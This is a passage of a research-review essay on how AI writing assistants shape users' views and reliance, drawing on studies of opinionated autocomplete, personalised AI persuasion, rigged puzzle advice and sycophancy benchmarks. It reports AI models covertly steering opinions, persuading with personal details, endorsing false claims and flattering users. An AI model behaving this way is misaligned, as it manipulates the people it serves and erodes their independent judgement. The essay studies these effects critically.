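Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, the study mostly measured the potential for distortion. Of the three kinds, reality distortion most often had severe potential, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development.

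These low rates are weak evidence about ordinary work. A severe case of reality distortion meant something like confirming a delusion or fabricating information. Turning "attendance rose" into "the programme works" would have counted as much less serious, and the screening might have excluded the conversation entirely. The study also covered only one company's product and looked at each conversation separately, so it couldn't track what people did afterwards.

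In one group of about 50 cases, users came back and said they had sent partners, relatives or people they were dating messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The study found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations. That is probably an undercount, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to tell the assistant.

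Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they hadn't noticed. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Still, users' approval is poor evidence that a framing served their goals.

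Sharma and colleagues regard deference as disempowering only when it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements or actions that don't fit the person's values. Children often defer appropriately to their parents, and patients to their doctors. The charity worker loses nothing by letting the assistant choose a chart if she has no view on charts and the one it chooses is accurate. But if she lets it choose what the charity is proud of, she may end up defending an aim that nobody there holds.

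### When users don't know what they want

*Position* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often start with only a vague idea and discover what they want by sketching, comparing and revising. An assistant that treats the first request as a complete statement of intent makes decisions that the user hasn't reached yet. The paper calls these failures "Fantasia interactions", after the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to do his chores and falls asleep while it floods the room.

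A polished answer may harm a user who hasn't yet formed a goal by anchoring her later thinking to that answer. It may also feel like progress while working against what a user wants in the long run. In one of the paper's examples, a burnt-out user asks for advice on being more productive. A list of productivity tips would answer the question without giving the user what she needs.

A serious objection to leaving the ends to users is that they may not know the alternatives. The charity worker may have focused on attendance only because the register was on her desk. Evaluators distinguish outputs, such as sessions held and people attending, from outcomes, such as people feeling less lonely, but she may never have come across the distinction. If so, an assistant that knows about it and says nothing is withholding the most useful thing it could tell her. Taking her request at face value isn't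 neutral either, because a tidier report about attendance makes attendance look even more like the point of the programme.

Clarifying questions may not be enough, because they usually assume that the user has an answer. If the assistant asks the worker for her main message, she will probably say "attendance". Jo and colleagues tried out two research systems designed for longer conversations. CollabLLM often produced polished work before the user had engaged with the key decisions, and STaR-GATE tended to ask generic questions that delayed useful help. These were the researchers' own qualitative judgements on scenarios they chose, so they don't show how often leading commercial assistants fail in the same way.

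The objection works against an assistant that only obeys, but it doesn't show that the assistant should choose the goal. If the worker hasn't yet formed a goal, the assistant can't simply infer one from her request, and her uncertainty also makes her easier to lead. Even if the assistant correctly predicts what she would choose after thinking about it, it can describe that option and let her confirm it, which usually takes a minute.

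Jo and colleagues want users to have more control, especially early on. They propose that an assistant identify the kind of task and how far the user's thinking has developed, then match its help to that stage. It would ask someone who has only a topic how the main ideas fit together, but would write the draft for someone who has a full outline. This is a research agenda, and the assistant could easily misjudge the stage. A worker who has spent a month agreeing the aims with her trustees, and needs clean copy by five o'clock, won't welcome questions about her purpose. She needs to be able to tell the assistant that she has already decided, and have it proceed on that basis.

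### Proposing a framing and leaving the choice

Suppose the worker asks for a tighter report and attaches her original grant application. A good assistant would tighten the report and keep "attendance rose". In a separate note, it would point out that the report uses attendance as the measure of success, while in the application she promised to reduce loneliness. It could offer to write a different opening based on the six interviews in her appendix, warn that six interviews are weak evidence, and ask which aim the trustees care about more.

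Because the note is separate, she can use the edit without accepting the new framing. She can open the application to check the reason for that framing. The warning about the interviews matters too, since an assistant that described only the advantages of its idea would be steering her toward it. If she replies that the funder has since asked for attendance figures only, the assistant should carry on with attendance and not slip loneliness back into the next draft.

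The order should change when the framing affects the whole job. If she asked for a new 20-page report, the assistant should raise the question before writing, because a finished draft with the wrong aim would waste her time and be hard to abandon. It could show her two opening paragraphs, one about attendance and one about loneliness, which may help her more than an abstract question about her goals.

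Even then, the assistant has chosen which two options she sees. If the trustees started the programme to train new volunteers, neither opening is right, and the assistant can't offer a better one until she tells it their reason.

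## How does an assistant's framing enter a person's work?

When the assistant shows the charity worker one opening about attendance and one about loneliness, she will probably spend the next few minutes comparing them, even though she is free to reject both. She may never remember that the trustees started the programme to train volunteers. Research on AI writing tools suggests that framings often enter people's work this way. A suggestion arrives before people have finished thinking, so they judge it instead of producing their own idea, and then build on whatever they accept.

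### The social media experiment

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest used an editor that offered to continue their text whenever they paused, much like autocomplete in an email program. Without telling the participants, the researchers had instructed the model behind the editor, GPT-3, to argue that social media is good for society when it helped one group and bad when it helped the other.

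People who wrote with the model were about twice as likely to argue for the view it favoured as people who wrote alone. Their opinions shifted too. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the model that favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The shift was about half a standard deviation in the writing and about a fifth of a standard deviation in the survey answers, which is small.

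Paid participants may have accepted suggestions to finish sooner, but that explains only part of the result. The writing shifted nearly twice as much among people who took less than 160 seconds as among those who took four to six minutes. Yet even the slower writers shifted, and on average people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text. Good arguments would presumably have won people over gradually, whereas the difference appeared from the first sentence. Jakesch and colleagues suspected that the suggestions had changed how people formed an opinion, but their data couldn't show how this happened.

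### From producing ideas to judging them

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) gave 19 people a similar task, then interviewed each for 30 to 45 minutes while replaying the session on screen. When a suggestion appeared, the interviewer paused the replay and asked what the person had been thinking and planning to write.

Most participants had started with material of their own, such as friends they had made during the pandemic. When they paused to work out the next sentence, the editor showed them a suggestion. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one said. "I'm reading the sentence." The same person tried typing fast enough to stop the suggestions from appearing.

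Once people were reading suggestions, they went from asking "What do I think about this?" to asking "Do I agree with this?" The second question is easier, and it leads people to accept far more, because they can agree with many sentences they would never have thought of writing. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Some people took the polished prose as a sign of expertise. Two said they read the first few suggestions carefully but later began accepting them without reading to the end.

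After accepting a suggestion, people made it their own by shortening it, replacing "however" with "but", or adding an example from their own lives. One participant was unsure that the benefits of social media outweighed the harms, so they deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" but kept the rest of the claim. The same participant accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people around the world, then felt it needed explaining, so they used a real personal experience to support a sentence the assistant had written.

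Rejecting a suggestion didn't always remove its influence. Two participants disagreed with the suggestions they saw and wrote counterarguments, so the assistant still picked the topic. Likewise, if the charity worker deletes "the programme works" and adds a paragraph on why attendance doesn't prove success, her report will be more accurate but still about attendance.

Bhat and colleagues call this pattern reactive writing. They compare it to a theory that the news media have more influence over what people think about than over what they think.

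### How closely the text followed the suggestions

Bhat and colleagues reanalysed 1,291 of the writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, including 462 without AI. They sorted the suggestions and essays into 20 topics. "Addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text that people wrote with it. Across all topics and both assistants, a topic's share of the suggestions accounted for 85% of the variation in its share of the finished text. When the researchers excluded text that people had accepted directly from the assistant, the figure was still 51%.

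Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the essay by 3.97. Counting only text that people typed themselves, the odds were multiplied by 1.65. If 20% of writers would have raised a topic anyway, which is odds of one to four, the first multiplier would bring the share to about 50% and the second to about 29%. Much of the effect therefore came from text that people had accepted word for word, but some of it remained in their own sentences.

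These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because its suggestions continued whatever the person had just typed, so someone who had begun a sentence about loneliness was more likely to get a suggestion about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is not strictly causal. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence, because assistants were assigned at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, while people with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections. Both groups covered a narrower range of ideas than people who wrote alone.

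The assistant saved people little time. On average, they took about 31% of their text from it but finished only 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds of a session of about 250. The researchers estimate that unaided writers' pauses would have triggered only 72 seconds of suggestions. People presumably spent the other 40 seconds or so reading and judging the suggestions.

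### Why people felt in control

The people Bhat and colleagues interviewed were confident that the writing was theirs. One realised that the essay had drifted from a neutral position but didn't mind, because "I can always change it". Another said the assistant hadn't influenced them, because they had turned down some of its suggestions. Both could delete any sentence they liked, but they couldn't control which ideas the assistant offered or know what they would have written if it had offered others.

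Most people in the 2023 experiment didn't notice the slant either. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the model said its suggestions were unbalanced. Among those who disagreed, 30% did, but more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. About a third of those who agreed and a fifth of those who disagreed thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with a total of 2,582 participants. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools with suggestions from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the position the suggestions supported than those of unaided writers. The shift also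 appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. A separate group who read the model's arguments as a list before writing moved less, so the arguments alone don't explain the effect.

The second experiment used GPT-4 and recorded people's opinions weeks beforehand. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with the model again moved towards its side, while the opinions of those who wrote alone did not change. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift.

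Warnings seem to work better when the persuasion is open. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to change 2,144 Americans' minds about economic policy. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had first heard that its training data favoured the opposing party. Those warnings gave people a partisan reason for distrust, which may explain the difference. Another possibility is that people arguing with a chatbot know they are in an argument, while people halfway through a sentence about fracking are concentrating on the topic. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that a warning might have to appear beside the suggestion itself. Someone who can't rely on noticing a slant may do better to write down her own view before she asks.

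### Chat assistants and open decisions

All the autocomplete experiments lasted only a few minutes and used models that are now several generations old and were deliberately set to favor one side. Bhat and colleagues say the effects may be weaker with more neutral models, or with chat tools that interrupt less. A chat assistant responds only when asked, but its first reply may contain a complete outline and determine more of a document than any single autocompleted sentence could.

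Abdulhai and colleagues, whose study of essay editing came up earlier, also had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness. They let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini however they liked, without instructing the model to take a side. Those who had it generate much of their text produced nearly 70% more essays that took no position. They noticed some of the effect, saying their essays were less creative and less in their own voice. Since people chose how much to use the assistant, those with weaker opinions may simply have used it more.

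In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people with investing experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, a decision with several defensible answers, and explain their reasons. Each person then discussed the ranking with GPT-5.4, which argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of the person's own. The model could use only evidence the participants already had. Afterwards, 47.1% of participants changed their ranking.

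For half the participants, the AI tied its arguments to personal details such as their job, age and household. Both groups heard the same facts about the companies, but 59.2% of this group changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the other group. Participants who heard the personalized arguments didn't rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy than the others did. They did report feeling more influenced (5.2 against 4.5 on a seven-point scale), so being aware of the influence didn't protect them from it in this case.

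Unlike the autocomplete users, these people had formed a view before the AI gave its own, and many still abandoned theirs. Some would probably have changed their minds anyway on a second look, but the experiment had no group without AI to show how many. The model also followed a script designed to persuade. There was no correct ranking, so nobody made a mistake by switching, but the ranking they moved towards didn't reflect any judgement about which companies were best.

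Much professional work begins before there are any options to rank, when people have only a pile of information. They must first work out what it means, which researchers call sensemaking. Cheng and Houben (2026), in *Who's Sense is This?*, argue that an AI's interpretation could do the most damage at this stage, because people's own understanding is still vague. For example, an assistant helping detectives might link a few clues into a convincing story before there is enough evidence, and the detectives might then look only for what fits it. Earlier research found a similar risk when people share their insights with each other too soon. *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work* (2026) questions whether new insights will still emerge once people hand interpretation over to AI. Neither paper measured how often any of this happens.

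### Would the effect be larger in a person's own project?

The charity worker has spent months on a programme she cares about, which is very different from writing five sentences on a topic a researcher chose. None of these experiments followed anyone through a project like hers, so the evidence is indirect.

The effect may be smaller for the worker because she knows her programme. Jakesch and colleagues picked social media partly because few people have entrenched views on it, and several people in the interviews rejected suggestions that didn't match what they knew or had lived through. In the investment experiment, 39% of the more experienced investors changed their ranking, compared with 52% of the less experienced, although that difference could be due to chance. Firm opinions may not prevent the effect, however, since the people who wrote about subjects such as the death penalty also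 shifted their views.

Other features of a long project could make the effect larger. A framing she accepts in the first week can determine which figures she collects, which headings she uses and what the assistant reads when she asks for the next draft. If its early suggestions are good, she may check later ones less. The more it knows about her work, the better it can tie its arguments to her circumstances, which made the difference in the investment experiment.

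Even an assistant that has read every file will lack some of the context. *How Much Can AI Understand?* (2026), which draws on research with Wikipedia editors, points out that people make sense of a discussion largely through what they already know about the participants and the community's norms. The charity's files, for example, may not record why the trustees chose this programme over another. An assistant that doesn't know the reason is more likely to frame the work wrongly, but a worker who does know it has a good chance of noticing the mistake if she stops to compare the framing with what she knows.

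The best evidence from real projects comes from grant proposals, in which researchers describe their own ideas and have a lot at stake. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) examined 5,700 confidential submissions and 131,000 funded awards from the US National Institutes of Health and National Science Foundation between 2021 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals*. The paper reports that proposals with more signs of AI involvement were more similar to work the same agency had recently funded.

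Personal commitment to a project evidently doesn't guarantee a distinctive proposal. But the study compared texts, so it can't show whether AI changed researchers' ideas or only how they described them. Researchers with more conventional ideas may also have used AI more. Sounding familiar may have been a sensible choice, since proposals with more AI involvement were more likely to win funding at the National Institutes of Health, though there was no such pattern at the National Science Foundation.

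So the effect is probably smaller than in the experiments on questions the worker has already settled, and could be as large or larger on questions she hasn't. An assistant is unlikely to persuade her that attendance fell if she knows it didn't. But if its first outline opens with attendance and she hasn't yet decided what the report is for, she may spend a month improving a report about attendance without ever deciding that attendance should be its subject.

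## How well do people tell good AI advice from bad?

Most of the evidence on whether people can tell good AI advice from bad comes from puzzles and quiz questions, because framings are hard to score. The findings seem to conflict. In some experiments, people accepted most of the AI's wrong answers, while experienced trivia players more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct ones.

### Puzzles with a rigged assistant

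*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people attempted puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as much as they liked. Hidden prompts made it give the correct answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation.

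In the first experiment, people without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with AI solved 71.0% when its answer was correct, about 25 points more, and 31.5% when it was wrong, about 14 points less. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time.

People with the assistant were also more confident in their answers, at 77% on average compared with 65% for those without it, even though about half its advice was wrong. Their confidence didn't fall reliably as the number of faulty answers rose.

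In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Working alone, they solved 32.6%, compared with 46.9% for people without a time limit. Under the time limit, people who regularly used the assistant solved 71.3% of the puzzles it got right but only 12.1% of those it got wrong.

In the third experiment, some participants could earn 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the faulty advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and also followed slightly more of the correct advice, so they were more discerning, not just more suspicious. Even so, they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles on which the AI was wrong, versus 64.2% when they worked without it. The experiment combined money with feedback, so it can't show which helped.

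Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender", but they accept that it can be the best policy when the AI is more accurate. Their figures support this. If people kept behaving as they did in the first experiment, the assistant would raise their overall accuracy if it was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles. With an assistant that was right on 90%, they would solve about 67%, compared with 46% on their own. But when they consulted it, they would still accept about eight in ten of its mistakes.

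### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Sometimes the right response is to give no answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and let participants decline any of them. They chose questions that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get wrong, so that sensible trust in a good source could not explain greater reliance on it.

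When no money was at stake, people declined to answer 17% to 44% of the time without AI, depending on the experiment, and 1% to 6% of the time with AI available. They answered more questions when AI was available but got 9.2% of all the questions right, compared with 27.5% without it. Some people must therefore have given up answers that were correct or that they could have worked out. In the one experiment that measured confidence when no money was at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

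Three of the experiments also paid some participants 10 cents for a correct answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one, and paid nothing for declining. With these incentives, people with AI consulted it less often when they had the choice and got more answers right, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. In one experiment, those without AI got 27% right and declined 41%, which works out to a loss of about 3 cents over the six questions. Those with AI got 16% right and declined 8%, for a loss of about 36 cents. The last experiment displayed the AI's answer automatically, and the result was much the same.

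These results don't show that people with a good assistant should say "I don't know" as often as people without one. Under the same payment rule, answering is worthwhile whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, so someone whose assistant is right 90% of the time should nearly always answer, and a confidence of 76 would be too low. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall by as much when the AI is usually correct.

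The danger in using a good assistant is the occasional question it can't answer. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried their questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, these stronger models often answered correctly, but all three failed on the hardest question. The charity worker asks a question like that when she asks why attendance rose, and the assistant can easily write a convincing paragraph about it.

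### Trivia teams that could mute the AI

The trivia tournaments described earlier gave people more reason to be careful. Gor and colleagues used 16 AI agents, which ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and were between 30% and 80% accurate on the tournament's questions. The question writers tried to make the questions hard for both people and AI. The rounds in which teams could mute an agent measured delegation, and the discussion rounds measured adoption.

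Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their agents than they would have by leaving them on, and these eight achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment. Another 73% came too late, often after the agent had already lost the team points, and 18% came too early. The early decisions were the larger errors, missing the best moment by about ten questions on average in a game of twenty. These figures are estimates, because nobody can know whether a player would have answered correctly if an agent had stayed silent.

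In the discussion rounds, teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time. After suggestions from two agents, the teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time. That was better than following an agent picked at random (59.4%), and even better than always knowing which agent to believe (77.6%).

Under-reliance was more common here than over-reliance, though both were rare. Teams that started with a wrong answer stuck with it in 3.9% of the cases where an agent had the right one, while teams that started with a right answer abandoned it for a wrong suggestion in 1.7% of cases. Confidence explains much of the under-reliance. Teams that felt sure of a wrong answer missed the agents' help 16.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for unsure teams.

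Agents did the most harm when they agreed with a team's mistake. When one agent repeated the team's wrong first answer and the other offered the correct one, teams kept the wrong answer 64.5% of the time (20 of 31 cases). With so few cases, the true rate could be quite different, but it is far above 3.9%. Teams almost never gave up a correct answer when an agent agreed with it, but they did in 8 of the 62 cases where neither agent agreed.

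When people and agents disagreed, choosing by the agents' stated confidence did barely better than chance. Of 307 revised answers where the agents hadn't settled the matter by agreeing, teams chose by confidence in only 11 and got 6 right. When they used their own knowledge to choose, they were right about 91% of the time. Teams also improved with practice. When the two agents disagreed, teams picked the correct one 75% of the time by the later rounds, up from 27% at the start.

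A user with a better assistant than these should expect her mistakes to shift further towards under-reliance, because more of the assistant's advice would be right. This evidence suggests that she is most likely to reject good advice when she feels sure.

### Questions on which the AI was unsure

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested people with a model's real, unaltered advice. They collected 1,886 questions on subjects including science, long texts and deception, then looked at those on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident. People saw the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, before giving their own. On the 46 questions the model had answered correctly, showing its suggestions raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 it had got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which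 could be due to chance.

The suggestions helped when the model was right but didn't help people catch its errors. People adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Unlike in Shaw and Nave's experiments, wrong advice didn't lower accuracy overall. One likely reason is that fewer than one in five people could answer those questions alone, so few had a correct answer to give up. Another is that the second suggestion was sometimes correct.

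*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similarly small difference. The AI in the experiment was right 75% of the time, and participants followed about 72% of its correct advice and 61% of its wrong advice.

Xu and colleagues also show that people can correct few errors when the AI is much more accurate than they are. Across most of the collection, the model answered 68.9% of questions correctly and a majority vote of people answered 49.9% correctly. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The best rule for choosing between their answers, based on how confident each was, was right on only 69.3%, and the study was too small to show that this gain over the model alone was real. However, the participants weren't specialists, and someone answering questions about her own workplace might correct far more of the model's errors.

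### What the meta-analyses found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports from the same analysis that the combination beat the better of the two by 0.46 when the human was stronger, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

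Most of those systems were older tools that sorted or predicted things, and the problem might be fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall gain or loss compared with the better party.

The October 2026 update doesn't support that hope. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers test the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples of the agents' work. Still, the update found the same pattern as the earlier analysis in an almost entirely different set of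 studies.

When an AI does better alone than people do with its help, those people must have lost more by departing from its good answers than they gained by correcting its bad ones. For example, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors diagnosed cases with or without GPT-4. The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. These group scores don't show when a particular doctor should defer to the AI, but the doctors evidently left a lot of useful help unused.

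### Why the results differ

The studies that recorded how often people followed good and bad advice gave these results:

| Study | How often the AI was right | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | About half the time, by design | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | 38%, on questions where it was unsure | 77% | 61% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 75% | 72% | 61% |
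| Gor and colleagues, discussion rounds | 59% | 94.4%, when the first answer was wrong | 1.7%, when the first answer was right |

The trivia players look far more discerning than everyone else partly because Gor and colleagues counted over-reliance only when a team gave up a correct first answer. In about half of all cases, the team had no answer or wasn't confident in it. The experts then deferred about as readily as anyone, adopting an AI answer 96% of the time, although the AI was right in only 73% of those cases.

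Giving an answer first may also have protected the players, since they could compare a suggestion with something they had already worked out. The protection isn't complete, because many of the investors in the earlier experiment ranked the companies themselves and still changed their rankings. In the puzzle experiments, nobody had to answer first. Some people who followed faulty advice would probably have made the same mistake alone, since the AI's wrong answer was the one that tempts most people, and people without AI got more than half the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy shows that the advice did harm, but 79.8% overstates how often it changed someone's mind.

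How often the AI is wrong also affects which mistakes people can make. In the film experiments the AI was almost always wrong, so participants had almost no opportunity to under-rely on it. There are few opportunities to over-rely on an AI that is nearly always right.

Expertise helps people resist bad AI advice, though not every kind. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on tutoring decisions. The two groups made similar numbers of mistakes without AI. When the AI was wrong, the online participants generally made more errors by following it than the tutors did. But when the AI gave only its reasoning, this difference was no longer clear. Experts may find a plausible argument harder to dismiss than a bare label.

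The trivia players also had prizes and their reputations at stake, and soon learned whether each answer was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that explanations from the AI were associated with better results than either party alone when people also learned whether they had been right, and with worse results without that feedback. This fits the third puzzle experiment, though studies with feedback may have differed in other ways too. Nobody has varied error rates, expertise, stakes and first answers within one experiment, so we can't say how much each contributes.

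### When the assistant is usually right

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates two reasons why people with an AI adviser may do poorly: they take too little advice, or they can't tell which advice is good. Its model can be applied to the earlier example of a 60% user and a 90% assistant, where both are right on 54 questions out of 100, only the assistant on 36 and only the user on 6. Her final score is therefore

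54 + 36 × (share of good advice she takes when she is wrong) + 6 × (share of bad advice she rejects when she is right).

If she were as discerning as the trivia teams, taking 94% of the good advice and rejecting 87% of the bad when no agent supported her, she would score about 93, compared with 90 for always following the assistant. With the rates from Xu and colleagues' study, 77% and 39%, she would score about 84, which is worse than always following it. This comparison is rough because Xu and colleagues didn't record people's first answers. But the formula shows why under-reliance becomes the more harmful habit as an assistant improves. Here, each percentage point of good advice she turns down lowers her score six times as much as each point of bad advice she accepts.

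Presenting AI advice better may not make people more discerning. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding explanations and a breakdown of the AI's advice led people to follow more of the correct advice (77.4%, up from 67.8%) but reject less of the wrong advice (35.4%, down from 43.8%). Their overall score for appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only because most of the advice was right. Someone who always followed it would have scored 75%.

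Overriding the assistant more often wouldn't help by itself. In that experiment, about two-thirds of the overrides rejected correct advice. That share would be higher if the assistant were more accurate and users followed its advice at the rates in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. If the assistant were right 90 times out of 100, for example, a user would reject about seven correct answers and two wrong ones, and accept the other eight wrong ones.

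The formula gives every mistake equal weight, but the charity worker shouldn't. Rejecting a better sentence might make her writing a little less clear, whereas accepting a false claim about the programme could lose the charity a funder's trust. She also lacks the quick feedback that seems to have made people more discerning. The trivia players heard the correct answer within minutes, but she may never find out whether "the programme works" was true.

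## Does an assistant judge the user's work independently?

If the charity worker never learns whether "the programme works" is true, she may treat the assistant's agreement as a second opinion. The agreement is a second opinion only if the assistant would have answered differently had the claim been false. AI models tend to favour whatever the user seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy when it makes the answer less accurate. The assistant may therefore be repeating her own framing back to her.

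Suppose an assistant that judges for itself endorses 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. It is then nine times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one. Now suppose it just repeats the user's view half the time. It will endorse 95% of her true claims and 55% of her false ones, so it is only 1.7 times as likely to endorse a true claim. Its objections are as informative as before, because it objects only when it has judged for itself. It objects to 45% of her false claims and 5% of her true ones, so it is still nine times as likely to object to a false claim. A user who suspects sycophancy should therefore discount praise much more than criticism.

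### How a user's view comes back

Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their replies. In *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a 2025 New York Times report republished by DT Next, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner says that users tend to like models that tell them they are great, so training can easily go too far in that direction.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the replies that raters preferred with those they rejected for 1,445 requests for advice, using data that developers train on. The preferred replies more often reassured the user (38% against 33%) and more often hedged (58% against 54%). These gaps are small, but training can amplify them over many comparisons. Raters showed no significant preference for replies that accepted the user's framing.

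An assistant may accept a user's framing for a simpler reason, which is that the request already contains it. If the charity worker asks "How do I show funders that the programme works?", her question assumes that it does. A model that answers her directly accepts that premise without flattering her.

### What ELEPHANT measures

ELEPHANT is a benchmark, or standard test, for this less obvious kind of sycophancy. It draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image that a person wants to maintain in front of others. The first version, which Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) described in *Social Sycophancy*, measured five behaviours:

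- **Emotional validation:** reassuring the user without any criticism.
- **Moral endorsement:** telling users they did nothing wrong when most people thought they did.
- **Indirect language:** hedging, or making suggestions where clear advice would be better.
- **Indirect action:** recommending only ways to cope or think differently, which leave the situation as it was.
- **Accepting framing:** adopting the assumptions in a question without challenging them.

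One person, for example, asked how to become more fearless after several bad longboarding falls and nearly getting hit by a car. A human adviser replied that the fear was healthy and worth keeping, while GPT-4o offered strategies for becoming fearless.

Across 3,027 requests for personal advice, the eight models in the first version accepted the user's framing 90% of the time, while people answering the same requests accepted it 60% of the time. In the 2026 version, which used 11 models and four measures instead of five, the rate for models was 88%. The human rate suggests that accepting a framing is often fine, as with a request for a recipe, where most people don't want to discuss whether to cook.

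The 2026 version also tests whether a model would have sided with the other party. Cheng and colleagues took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts where readers had cleared the poster, and had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's side. When models could say only whether the user was at fault, they cleared both sides in 48% of pairs. Some of those verdicts may be defensible, since a wrongdoer's version of events can leave out the worst parts. But if a model clears nearly everyone who asks, users learn little from its verdict.

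The most recent figures come from Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. Most researchers test models through an API, the connection programmers use, but the public mostly uses chat apps. Klem and Peters tested both in April and May 2026. They measured accepted framing on 1,000 posts by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong, and ran the two-sided test on 1,000 pairs of stories.

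| Model | Framing accepted, API | Framing accepted, app | Both sides cleared, API | Both sides cleared, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63% | 93% | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 60% | 22% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 59% | 11% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62% | 63% | 82% | 43% |

The apps were usually more sycophantic than the APIs, especially ChatGPT, but DeepSeek's app cleared both sides far less often than its API did. Companies add their own instructions to their apps, often to make them warmer, but the experiment can't show whether that caused the difference.

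The framing percentages are probably too high. GPT-4o scored the replies, and in a sample of 100 it found accepted framing in 53%, while two people scoring the same replies found it in 31% and 36%. The comparison between apps and APIs is more reliable, as long as GPT-4o overcounted equally for both. The tests also cover only quarrels and personal problems, and an assistant may be more willing to challenge a sentence in a report than a user's account of a fight with her sister.

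### How the wording of a request changes the answer
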